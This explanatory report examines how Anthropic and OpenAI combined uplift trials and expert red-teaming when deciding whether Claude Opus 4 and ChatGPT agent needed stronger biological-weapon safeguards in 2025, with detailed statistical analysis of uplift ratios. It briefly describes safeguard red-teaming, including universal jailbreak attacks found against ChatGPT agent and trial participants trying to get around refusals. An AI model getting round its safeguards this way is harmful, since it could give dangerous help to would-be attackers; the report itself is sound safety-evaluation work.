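# How frontier AI developers combined uplift trials and expert red-teaming in biological threshold decisions

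## What were the companies deciding, and what can each kind of test show?

Before releasing a new model, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test whether it can help people make biological weapons. Much of this testing is automated, but two methods involve people using the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people with the model and people with only other resources, such as the internet, perform the same task. In expert red-teaming, specialists question and steer the model to find out what dangerous help it can give, and report their judgement. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both kinds of evidence when each applied stronger safeguards to a new model in mid-2025.

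Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. In its *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety test results, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold that requires these safeguards, but could not clearly rule this out. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and kept the option of removing the safeguards if further testing put Opus 4 below the threshold. Anthropic said it had ruled out any need for the next level, ASL-4, and it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 protections.

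In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains a very similar disclaimer, stating that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. Both decisions were precautionary classifications, meaning that the developer applied a threshold's safeguards without having shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

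### The thresholds, and the rule for doubtful cases

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company sets in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), defined in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025. A model reaches it if people with only a basic STEM background, working alone or together, would get significant help from it in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The model's help is measured against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

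The policy words this threshold in two ways. The appendix has the "or" just quoted, while a summary table near the front has "create/obtain and deploy". On a literal reading, a model that helped only with production would meet the appendix wording but not the table's. Anthropic continued to use both versions, with "and" in the system card and "or" in a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its account of the new safeguards. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems to, because Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list, which it treats as sensitive, of particular capabilities that would lead it to strengthen protections.

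OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A shorter version of the threshold refers to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On a strict reading, OpenAI's threshold is slightly higher than Anthropic's, because help would count only if it enabled the novice to create a working threat.

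Both thresholds describe a change in what a person can do. A model could answer every question in a virology exam and remain below both if novices could have found the same answers without it or could not use them. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot show whether it has crossed either threshold, so the companies brought in novices and experts.

Anthropic's policy also covered inconclusive evidence. A model could stay under ASL-2 only if the company showed that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic needed a convincing map of how someone might misuse the model and strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's must also have failed to get useful results from it. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much further training and better prompting might improve the scores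 before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The company has since replaced this text, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

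OpenAI's framework has no such automatic default. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including the test results. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, and OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendations. The framework does commit the company to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold. But OpenAI chose to be cautious after an inconclusive result, whereas a written rule required it at Anthropic, so OpenAI's reasons need to be examined separately.

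A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in evaluation is meant to show that it has crossed one. To rule a danger out, testers want a task easier than the real one, so that a model's failure is informative. To rule it in, they need a task about as hard as the real one, because success on an easier task proves little. Anthropic set cutoffs for both on one group of automated virology tasks: a score under 50% rules out the ASL-3 concern, a score over 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything between calls for more evaluation. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. It describes rule-in tests as much harder to run, typically because they involve uplift trials, and it prioritized ruling things out for Opus 4. The tests were therefore never likely to show that the model had crossed CBRN-3.

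### How an uplift trial works

The researchers first recruit people who, like the novice in the threshold, have some technical education but no training in the dangerous speciality. They use contractors or students because real would-be attackers are not available. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most participants will be college students who are already well motivated and used to AI systems. No one knows how closely such people resemble a malicious novice.

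The researchers then divide the participants into a group that gets the model and the internet and a control group that gets only the internet. If they assign people at random, the groups should be about equally able on average, and the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model. OpenAI used a variant of this design in its test with novices, having each person take one quiz without a language model and another with ChatGPT agent.

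All participants get the same task, or one as similar as the design allows. Researchers cannot ask them to make a weapon, so the task has to be a proxy. Participants may write a plan, answer long questions, or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. Graders mark the results against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must contain, and they often give partial credit.

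The last step is the comparison. One common measure is the uplift ratio, the mean score of participants with the model divided by the mean score of those without it:

uplift ratio = mean score with the model ÷ mean score without the model

The ratio of the model group's average score to the control group's means little without the raw scores. If the control group averages 20% and the model group 50%, the ratio is 2.5. If they average 40% and 70%, the gain is still 30 percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.75. With a control average of 40%, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, because scores stop at 100%.

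The ratio is also fragile when groups are small. Suppose ten control participants would each score 20%. If one of them secretly uses a chatbot at home and scores 80%, the control average rises to 26%, and the ratio drops from 2.5 to about 1.9. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists several ways a control group can be contaminated. Participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, a performance bonus may tempt them to do so, and people who know each other may discuss the task. Even control participants who follow the rules now meet AI-generated text in ordinary web searches. This matters especially for these two thresholds because Anthropic measures against the resources of 2023 and OpenAI against those of 2021, while a control group in 2025 searches the 2025 internet. These problems probably make trials understate uplift. Anthropic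 conceded that the comparison with 2023 is hard in practice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A trial can produce a ratio of one (no effect), or less than one if a model's confident mistakes lead people away from answers they would have found themselves.

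### How expert red-teaming works

Expert red-teaming has no control group and usually no fixed task. The company selects specialists in fields such as biosecurity or virology and gives them a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Refusals would keep the experts from seeing what the model can do, and a determined attacker might get past them. Anthropic requires its testers to assume that attackers could steal the model's weights or use jailbreaks, prompts that get around its protections. OpenAI likewise wants capability tests to use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But the helpful-only version can be weaker than the final one. On one virology task, Anthropic found that the final versions, which had safety training, scored higher. Anthropic's outside experts tested both kinds of version.

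The specialists then probe the model freely, which can take a few hours or a few days. They play an adversary with a particular aim, press the model when an answer is vague, and ask about the steps where they know real projects tend to fail. At the end they write up their findings and how they interpret them. For Opus 4, the experts had to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use, and Anthropic set no numerical pass mark. OpenAI surveyed experts, who scored the model on its tasks and estimated how much it would help users of various skill levels.

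### What each method can establish

An uplift trial measures a model's effect on people who do not know the subject. Experts pretending to be novices cannot reproduce the questions these people ask, the answers they misread, or the points at which they give up.

But a trial measures this effect on a proxy task. Anthropic described text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, in which an attacker must also obtain materials, persist through failure, and have tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that it matters, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic was unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

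The CBRN-3 attacker also has up to a year, while a trial participant may have two days or only an hour. Over a year, a novice would learn what to ask the model, but could also read more of what is already online. Average scores with and without the model would therefore both rise, and the ratio between them could move in either direction.

An expert can establish that dangerous help is present and correct. Novices can't judge this because they can't tell a sound protocol from a plausible wrong one. A grading rubric covers only what its writers foresaw. However, the expert has to guess whether a novice would obtain the help and be able to use it. This is hard for a specialist, who knows the vocabulary, recognises bad answers and may have forgotten what it was like to lack that knowledge. With no control group, the expert must also estimate from experience how much of the help was available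 without the model. A failed search for dangerous help also proves less than a successful one. OpenAI regards the abilities elicited from a frontier model in any single attempt as a lower bound on what may emerge in use.

### An invented case of disagreement

Suppose a company were worried about beginners making good hard cheese from supermarket milk. Suppose also that most beginners fail at one step, because much of this milk has been heat-treated in a way that leaves the curd too soft to cut.

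A professional cheesemaker spends a day with the model. She immediately asks how to get a firm curd from heat-treated milk, and the model gives her a correct procedure, including which cartons to avoid and what to add to the others. She reports that the model supplies the missing step in full. Twenty beginners then write plans, ten with the model and ten with only the internet. Those with the model ask for a cheddar recipe, but none of them thinks to mention what milk they have, and they get a good recipe for fresh farm milk. The plans score an average of 44% with the model and 40% without it, a ratio of 1.1.

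Both results are correct. The cheesemaker found out what the model could provide, and the trial measured what beginners got from it in the time they had. But a small change could close the gap between them, which makes the release decision harder. A post on a hobby forum telling people to mention their milk might be enough, or a minor update that makes the model ask about the milk without being prompted. A second trial would then produce a very different result with nearly the same model, and the cheesemaker's report would have been the better forecast. If neither happens, the safeguards would inconvenience honest cheesemakers with no benefit.

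In the reverse case, the cheesemaker tries the model on rinds and ageing, catches several mistakes, and concludes that it offers nothing beyond a standard handbook. The beginners do far better with the model than without it (60% against 24%, a ratio of 2.5). They could all have found the handbook online, but they had no one to put the steps in order, explain the terms and check the quantities. The expert gave no weight to this help because she didn't need it herself.

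The same figures also have a less alarming explanation. If the rubric awards a point for every stage a plan covers, a model that writes complete-looking plans will raise the scores even where the cheese would still fail. In that case, the cheesemaker was right. To find out which explanation is correct, someone has to check the plans for errors that would have made the whole attempt fail.

Under a rule like Anthropic's, the company might be unable to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold if an expert is alarmed but the trial finds little or no uplift, or if the trial finds a high uplift ratio but the expert is unimpressed. To claim that a model had crossed the threshold, a developer would want the expert and the trial to agree, on tasks much closer to developing a weapon than writing a plan is.

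### Red-teaming of the safeguards

The same word, red-teaming, also covers work with a different purpose. In safeguard red-teaming the testers try to bypass a model's protections, and they work on the protected product. The question of what the unprotected model could do does not arise. The specialists may have the same qualifications, which makes the two easy to confuse. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had sixteen people with biosafety-relevant doctorates try to get past its safeguards. They and others sent in 

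reports of what they found. The sixteen made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, identified seven universal attacks, methods that defeat the protections reliably across many requests. OpenAI says that it patched all seven, and that it either fixed each of the 16 or decided on review that the content was allowable. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for such attacks through a bug bounty, which it first ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, behind the new ASL-3 filters, as Anthropic recounts.

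Success means something different in capability tests and safeguard tests. If an expert gets a correct and dangerous protocol from a helpful-only model, the developer has evidence about whether the model meets the capability threshold. A tester who gets past the filters of a finished product shows the developer a flaw to fix, but little about whether the model would have helped a novice enough to meet that threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, capability tests first determine whether a model needs ASL-3 safeguards, and safeguard tests then determine whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

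OpenAI's system card adds to the confusion by using the heading "Red teaming for novice uplift" for a test that was designed like an uplift trial. People without a biology background took quizzes with and without ChatGPT agent. The card places this test among the safeguard tests and elsewhere calls it one, and OpenAI ran it on a pre-release version of the product, so a low score could reflect the product's protections as much as any limit in the model.

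## What had tests shown before the decisions of 2025?

### Trials with the models of 2023

Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, ran the earliest trial in 2023. They had teams write plans for a biological attack, some using a language model and others only the internet. They called the work red-teaming, but its control group made it closer to an uplift trial. They found no statistically significant difference between the plans, but thought it prudent to keep watching as models developed. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic cited the experiment because its design resembled the company's own trials, and added that models had become substantially better by mid-2025. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named the model when citing the result, and the experiment came with no rating.

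At the end of January 2024, OpenAI reported a larger trial, of GPT-4 with a hundred participants, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had five supervised hours to complete five written tasks designed by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The tasks covered the stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, but each concerned a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

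On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than those without it, and the students 0.25 more. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI thought some of the gain in completeness might come from the length of model-written text, since people searching the web don't write down everything they find. It found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

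None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make fifty comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all fifty, a difference counted as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand trials, rather than the usual one in twenty. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help.

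The gap between experts and students is also hard to interpret, because the experts used a helpful-only GPT-4 while the students used the standard version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get around the safety training. The people closest to the novices in OpenAI's later threshold therefore had the more restricted model, and their smaller gain may reflect refusals more than limits in GPT-4's knowledge. The students were also not very typical novices, as OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25.

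OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and did not assign the result a risk rating. It suggested several reasons why its conclusion differed from that of Mouton and colleagues at RAND, including its larger sample, its different rubric and its experts' use of a helpful-only model. Its participants also worked alone for a few hours, while RAND's worked in teams for much longer.

Later in 2024, OpenAI ran a similar study with the newer GPT-4o. This time it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. This design can separate the effect of refusals from the effect of the model's knowledge. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN risk, the lowest of the four levels it then used (Low, Medium, High and Critical).

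### A laboratory pilot with eight people

All of these trials tested written work, but in 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology protocols in a laboratory, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. It did not publish the results until September 2025, and did not tie any safety level to them.

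A trial with eight people can show very little about uplift. Suppose Anthropic split them into two groups of four, and all four people with Claude completed a task but only one of the others did. A gap at least that large in Claude's favour would occur about 7% of the time even if Claude made no difference. Only a result of four against none would pass the usual test for statistical significance. The pilot was even less informative because its control group did well, which left little room for Claude to improve results. Anthropic accepted that the pilot gave no strong evidence about uplift in either direction.

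The pilot provides somewhat more evidence about tacit knowledge. A few people succeeded at the bench with instructions from the internet, although some biosecurity experts expect novices to fail there however good their instructions are. Anthropic took this to suggest that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many have claimed. But the protocols were basic, and people who succeed with them might still fail at the much harder work of making a weapon. If Anthropic's reading is right, there is more reason for concern, because a good written plan brings a novice closer to a working result. Trials that measure only plans would then deserve more weight.

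### OpenAI's first Medium ratings

OpenAI's risk ratings rose in September 2024 with o1-preview, its first model to reason through a problem at length before answering. The company found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" (quoted in Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*), and it rated both Medium. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI did not rate them higher because such experts already know a great deal and, in its view, non-experts could not use the models to create a threat.

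Medium and High thus differed mainly in who benefited. At that time, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly objected that a finding about trained experts doesn't show whether the model can help a novice. Experts may gain more from a model because they ask better questions, or less because they need it less, and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial could not separate these effects.

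OpenAI kept the Medium rating for the full version of o1, released in December 2024, again because it found that the model could help experts with planning. Much of the evidence now came from questions put to the model alone. On a multiple-choice set covering tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, every model tested beat the median expert's score of 57%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. For another set, OpenAI collected fifty open-ended problems that virologists and molecular biologists had met in their careers. Such questions are much cheaper than a trial and easy to repeat with each new model. They can test whether a model can supply unwritten advice, but not whether a beginner would know to ask for it. OpenAI also gave a Medium rating to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from January 2025 (*o3-mini System Card*).

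### The trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with the results of an uplift trial much longer than OpenAI's. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The participants were Anthropic employees and outsiders from Sepal, a contractor. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

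The outsiders averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift ratio was about 2.1 in both groups, even though the employees presumably knew better how to use Claude. Scores varied much more among people who had the model, and one employee reached 91%. However, Anthropic reported that even the highest-scoring plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

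Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80% in the model group would indicate ASL-3 capability. Based on its threat analysis, it also judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The trial's results were below all three figures.

Deloitte's staff also did the expert red-teaming, over three days. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made critical errors that would have prevented real success. Some experts thought these errors were too frequent for anyone to complete the whole process, while others pointed to notable improvements at particular stages. The experts' findings therefore agreed with the trial's, but this is less reassuring than agreement between two separate groups would be. The same firm graded the plans and probed the model, so any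 mistaken idea it had about which steps matter would have affected both results.

Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 after finding it still "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. It also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and had already begun preparing them.

Three months later, Anthropic reported a new uplift ratio of 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Deloitte's updated rubric. The gain above a ratio of one was half what it had been under the earlier rubric.

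A change of rubric can lower the ratio in different ways. If the new rubric gave everyone 25 more points for things that anyone can look up, the outsiders' averages would rise from 24% without the model and 50% with it to 49% and 75%. The ratio would fall to 1.53, although the model would still add 26 points. If stricter marking instead cut the model group's average to 37% and left the control group's at 24%, the ratio would be almost the same, but the model would add only 13 points. Stricter marking of the model-assisted plans is the more likely explanation, because the internet-only group in Anthropic's next trial scored about as low as this control group.

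Ratios from different rounds are therefore comparable only if the same rubric produced them. Anyone measuring the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor has to start from 1.53, because starting from 2.1 would hide much of the increase. Anthropic also kept its limits of 2.8 and 5 when the rubric changed. If the new rubric lowers every ratio by the same proportion, a model that scores 2.8 on it would have scored about 3.8 on the old one. The new rubric may well measure a plan better, but it may also have made the limits harder to reach.

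### "On the cusp": deep research and o3

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, covers a model that searches the web at length and writes reports on what it finds. OpenAI rated the model Medium in biology, for the same reason as o1. But it added that several of its evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is the threshold for a High rating. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future". This seems to be the first time OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp".

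The biology section of the card contains six sets of questions and some probing by experts, but no controlled trial. These were deep research's best scores on four of the sets:

| Questions | Deep research | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images (multiple choice) | 62% | lower on average |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 72% | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% by consensus |
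| Repairing faulty laboratory protocols (short answers) | 28% | 42% at the median, 54% by consensus |
| Hazardous knowledge in biology (multiple choice) | 90% | no baseline given |

Deep research did well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. OpenAI considered the short-answer version of the protocol questions harder and more realistic than the original multiple-choice version, and the model scored well below the median expert on it. A novice in the lab has no list of answers to choose from, so this result may be the system card's best argument for a Medium rating.

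Specialists from Signature Science, a contractor, tested whether a version of the model without the final safety training could come up with novel biological threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at this kind of reasoning, but none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible. Because the High threshold concerns helping novices with known threats, this testing did little to settle how close the model was to reaching it.

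Other experts made the judgement about novices. After making limited use of the model and seeing OpenAI's evaluation results, they thought that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. Their opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because they based it partly on the results of the question sets and so did not check those results independently. They also answered a slightly different question, because a model could meaningfully help a novice without fully enabling them. OpenAI placed its models roughly between these two levels when it called them "on the cusp".

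Deep research ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI released o3 itself in April 2025, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Ho and Berg (2025) counted four biology evaluations in the two models' system card. People graded the open-ended answers in one, and a computer could grade the other three. Ho and Berg also found that the biology section was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI did not place o3 at High. In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, still expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

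### What each company had learned by April 2025

OpenAI had learned that a convincing human trial was difficult to arrange. It wanted as few participants as possible in its GPT-4 study because each one spent an afternoon learning about biological threats, and it expected to repeat the study with later models. But a trial able to detect moderate effects needed many more participants. OpenAI had also come to doubt the usual significance tests. These mainly guard against false alarms, but in a test meant to warn of danger, missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

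By February 2025, OpenAI also saw its long-form questions about biological threats approaching saturation, the point where models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. In addition, a model that can browse the web may find the answers to any published test. OpenAI was investing in harder evaluations that better reflected real risks.

Anthropic's automated tests also became less useful for ruling out risk as its models improved. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had already passed the human baseline on one virology test. Anthropic stopped treating LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory skills, as a valid rule-out evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task, which was inconclusive because it fell between Anthropic's two cutoffs. The result was clearer on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where the model beat experts on 17, well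 below the limit of 27. Epoch AI argued that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on its uplift trial and on Deloitte's experts to justify keeping a model at ASL-2.

The companies had also differed on how much uplift is too much. In 2024, OpenAI had listed this as an open research question. Anthropic had chosen numerical thresholds, which it derived for a trial under real-world conditions. It applied similar thresholds to written plans and called this conservative.

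## What did Anthropic's uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 find?

Anthropic applied its limits of 2.8 and 5 again when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before their release in May 2025. People who used Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people who had only the internet, but the uplift ratio was below 2.8, the highest level at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Anthropic still concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. A ratio below 2.8 is consistent with that conclusion because a trial with so few people can measure the ratio only roughly.

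### How Anthropic ran the trial

Anthropic hired participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply contractors for AI training and testing. It formed groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic published a single control average, so it apparently compared both models with the same control group.

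Participants could use any software they liked, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. Those with Claude could use its Research tools and extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. The trial therefore measured the gain from the whole product, and some of that gain may have come from faster searching rather than from the model's knowledge. This is a fair test for the threshold, because someone misusing Claude through an ordinary account would have the same features. Someone who stole the model's weights would have to rebuild those features.

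The February trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included Anthropic employees, but this one used only outside contractors, who are probably closer to the novice in the threshold than people who work with Claude every day. Anthropic called them novices, but in its account of the trial it did not describe their education or say whether it assigned them to groups at random. The groups were so small that if two or three people with some biology coursework happened to be in the Opus 4 group, the ratio would rise even without help from the model.

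Staff at Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covers the key steps of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic has not published the rubric and said only that the scores reflect how close, in biomolecular terms, a participant's work came to a working solution. A plan could therefore receive most of the points and still contain a mistake that made it useless. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, the graders did not know who had used the model. Anthropic did not say whether Deloitte's graders knew, and text written with Claude may be easy to recognise.

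### The scores

| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic calculated these ratios itself, presumably from unrounded scores, since the rounded averages would give 1.68 and 2.52. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53 on the updated rubric, only slightly below Sonnet 4. The gain with Opus 4, measured as the distance above a ratio of one, was almost three times the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

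Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4. The term presumably means errors serious enough to make a plan fail, as it did in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system card shows these failures in a chart but gives no count in the text. In September 2025, Anthropic added that people with the Claude 4 models, and with Opus 4 in particular, had written plans with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. Opus 4 therefore seems to have helped people avoid such errors as well as cover more of the rubric.

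### A result under the limit

Anthropic kept its February limits, under which significant additional risk started at a ratio of 5, and added a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as another way to reach that risk level. It attached no consequence to ratios between 2.8 and 5. Taken literally, these limits put both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the acceptable range. However, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar but that the result for Opus 4 was "sufficiently close" to leave the question open.

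This follows from Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases, which required the stronger safeguards unless a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The risk stops being acceptable at a ratio of 2.8, but a model just under that limit is not far below it. Anthropic never put a number on "sufficiently far". Opus 4's ratio was about 10% below the limit, and Sonnet 4's was about 39% below.

A small change in either group's average score would have brought Opus 4 to the 2.8 threshold. If the Opus 4 group still averaged 63%, the ratio would reach 2.8 with a control group average of 22.5% instead of 25%. In a control group of nine, one person of average ability giving up early and scoring close to zero could cause that drop. The ratio would also have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70%. The next model needed only a small improvement to reach the threshold, since the increase from Claude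 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 was about four times as large as the remaining gap.

### How much chance could have moved the ratio

Anthropic did not publish an error range for the ratio. This report's own calculation uses only the averages, "±" figures and group sizes that the company published.

The main difficulty is that Anthropic did not explain what "±" means in this trial. It could be a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the group's true average given the chance involved in who took part. It could also be a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual participants' scores differed. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average, because a standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39. Scores that average 25% can vary that much only if nearly everyone scores near 0% or 100%, and nobody is likely to have scored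 near 100% on a plan with critical failures.

The errors of a ratio are lopsided. If the control group's true average were 19%, six points lower than measured, the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. If it were six points higher, at 31%, the ratio would fall only to 2.0. Statisticians usually deal with this by working out the error on the logarithm of the ratio, where it is roughly symmetrical, and converting the result back at the end. On the logarithmic scale, the error of an average is approximately its standard error divided by the average itself. The errors of two separate groups then combine as follows:

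error of log ratio ≈ √[(standard error with model ÷ mean with model)² + (standard error of control ÷ mean of control)²]

If "±" is a 95% interval, the 95% range for the ratio of the two groups' averages is about 1.4 to 4.4. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the standard error in both groups is 13 ÷ 1.96, or 6.6 points. This is 0.105 of the Opus 4 group's average and 0.265 of the control group's. Combined, these give a standard error of 0.285 for the logarithm of the ratio. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.56, which corresponds to a factor of 1.75 in the ratio itself. The range therefore runs from 2.53 ÷ 1.75 to 2.53 × 1.75.

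If "±" is a standard deviation, the standard error is smaller, because averaging over several people cancels out some of their differences. For nine people it is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points. The same steps give a factor of 1.44 and a range of about 1.8 to 3.6. A stricter method for small groups would widen this range slightly, to 1.7 to 3.8.

The table shows the ranges for both models. Its last two columns give the rough probability that the true ratio was above 2.8, assuming no other information about it.

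| If "±" is | Opus 4 range | Sonnet 4 range | Chance Opus 4 is above 2.8 | Chance Sonnet 4 is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 95% interval | 1.4–4.4 | 0.95–3.0 | 36% | 5% |
| a standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8–3.6 | 1.2–2.5 | 29% | under 1% |

Both ranges for Opus 4 include 2.8, and both imply roughly a one-in-three chance that the true ratio was higher. Those odds are too high for a company that has promised to show that a model is well below a limit. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore defensible on its own numbers, whichever meaning of "±" is right. The company may have reasoned this way, or it may have just judged 2.53 too close to 2.8.

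The February trial provides weak evidence that "±" is a standard deviation. Anthropic's employees averaged 57% ± 20% with Claude, and the best scored 91%. If there were about nine employees and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected best score would be near 87%. If the 20 points were a 95% interval instead, individual scores would be so spread out that the expected best score would exceed 100%. The evidence is weak because it rests on one person's score in a group of unknown size.

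By the same arithmetic, a trial of this size could have excluded 2.8 only if it had measured a ratio of about 1.6 or lower, if "±" is a 95% interval, or about 1.9 or lower, if it is a standard deviation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53 would have been low enough in both cases, if its trial was about as precise. Sonnet 4's 1.70 would have been low enough only if "±" is a standard deviation.

Sonnet 4's ratio is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially because Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic called these results initial and planned further analysis, which it did not expect to change the decision. It also had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was clearly behind Opus 4. The trial supports that ordering fairly well, since the Opus 4 group scored 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 or 11 points, depending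 again on what "±" means.

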